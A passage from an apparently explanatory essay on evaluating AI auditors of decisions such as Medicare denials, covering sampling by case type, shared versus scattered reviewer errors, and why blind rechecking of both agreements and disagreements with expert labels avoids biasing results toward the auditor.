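A random sample can also miss a repeated mistake. A sample of 200 passed decisions would contain fewer than two missed maintenance denials on average, and there is about a one in six chance that it would contain none. Sampling by type of case works better. If the auditor had passed 300 maintenance denials in total, a random 50 of them would contain about 13 failures, too many to attribute to chance.

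However, a repeated mistake is much easier to fix once someone discovers it. The operator can correct the prompt, search for every maintenance denial and audit them all again. Making people more consistent is slower. The King County inspectors spent a day a week on this for months and still differed substantially afterwards.

Scattered errors are also unfair. An asylum seeker whose chances depend on which judge hears the case has no more reason to accept the result than a patient whose whole group the auditor has misjudged. When an auditor applies the same reading to everyone, the people affected at least share an error they can challenge, if they can find out about it.

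Human reviewers also sometimes share the same errors. When King County began displaying restaurant ratings, its inspectors cited fewer critical violations. Ho and Elias report that independent observers found no appreciable change in the underlying risks, so the inspectors had apparently become more lenient as a group. Reviewers at a health plan who all learned from the same inaccurate manual would make the same mistake.

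### Agreement and correctness

When human reviewers share a mistake, an auditor that makes the same mistake can look accurate. Suppose the experts who label Medicare denials all believe that coverage requires the patient to improve. They would mark the original denial for the man with Parkinson's disease as sound. An auditor that correctly applied section 409.32(c) would flag it, and the operator would record a false alarm. If the designer then revised the prompt to match the labels, the auditor would stop flagging this error.

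In a less extreme example from Bhaladhare's results, an organisation claimed to follow good practices on two items but supplied no documents. Both human reviewers scored these items 3 out of 5 because the claims were specific and plausible, while the model scored them 1. Bhaladhare takes this as a sign that the model was too strict, but the model's score would be easier to defend in an audit where the organisation has to prove its claims with documents.

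Experts should record the provision and document they relied on for each label, so that others can check it. Where the auditor and the label differ, a third expert can decide between them without knowing which came from the model. That expert should also recheck a random share of the cases where the auditor and the label agree. Rechecking only the disagreements would bias the comparison in the auditor's favour, because any change to a label could only increase its agreement with the auditor.
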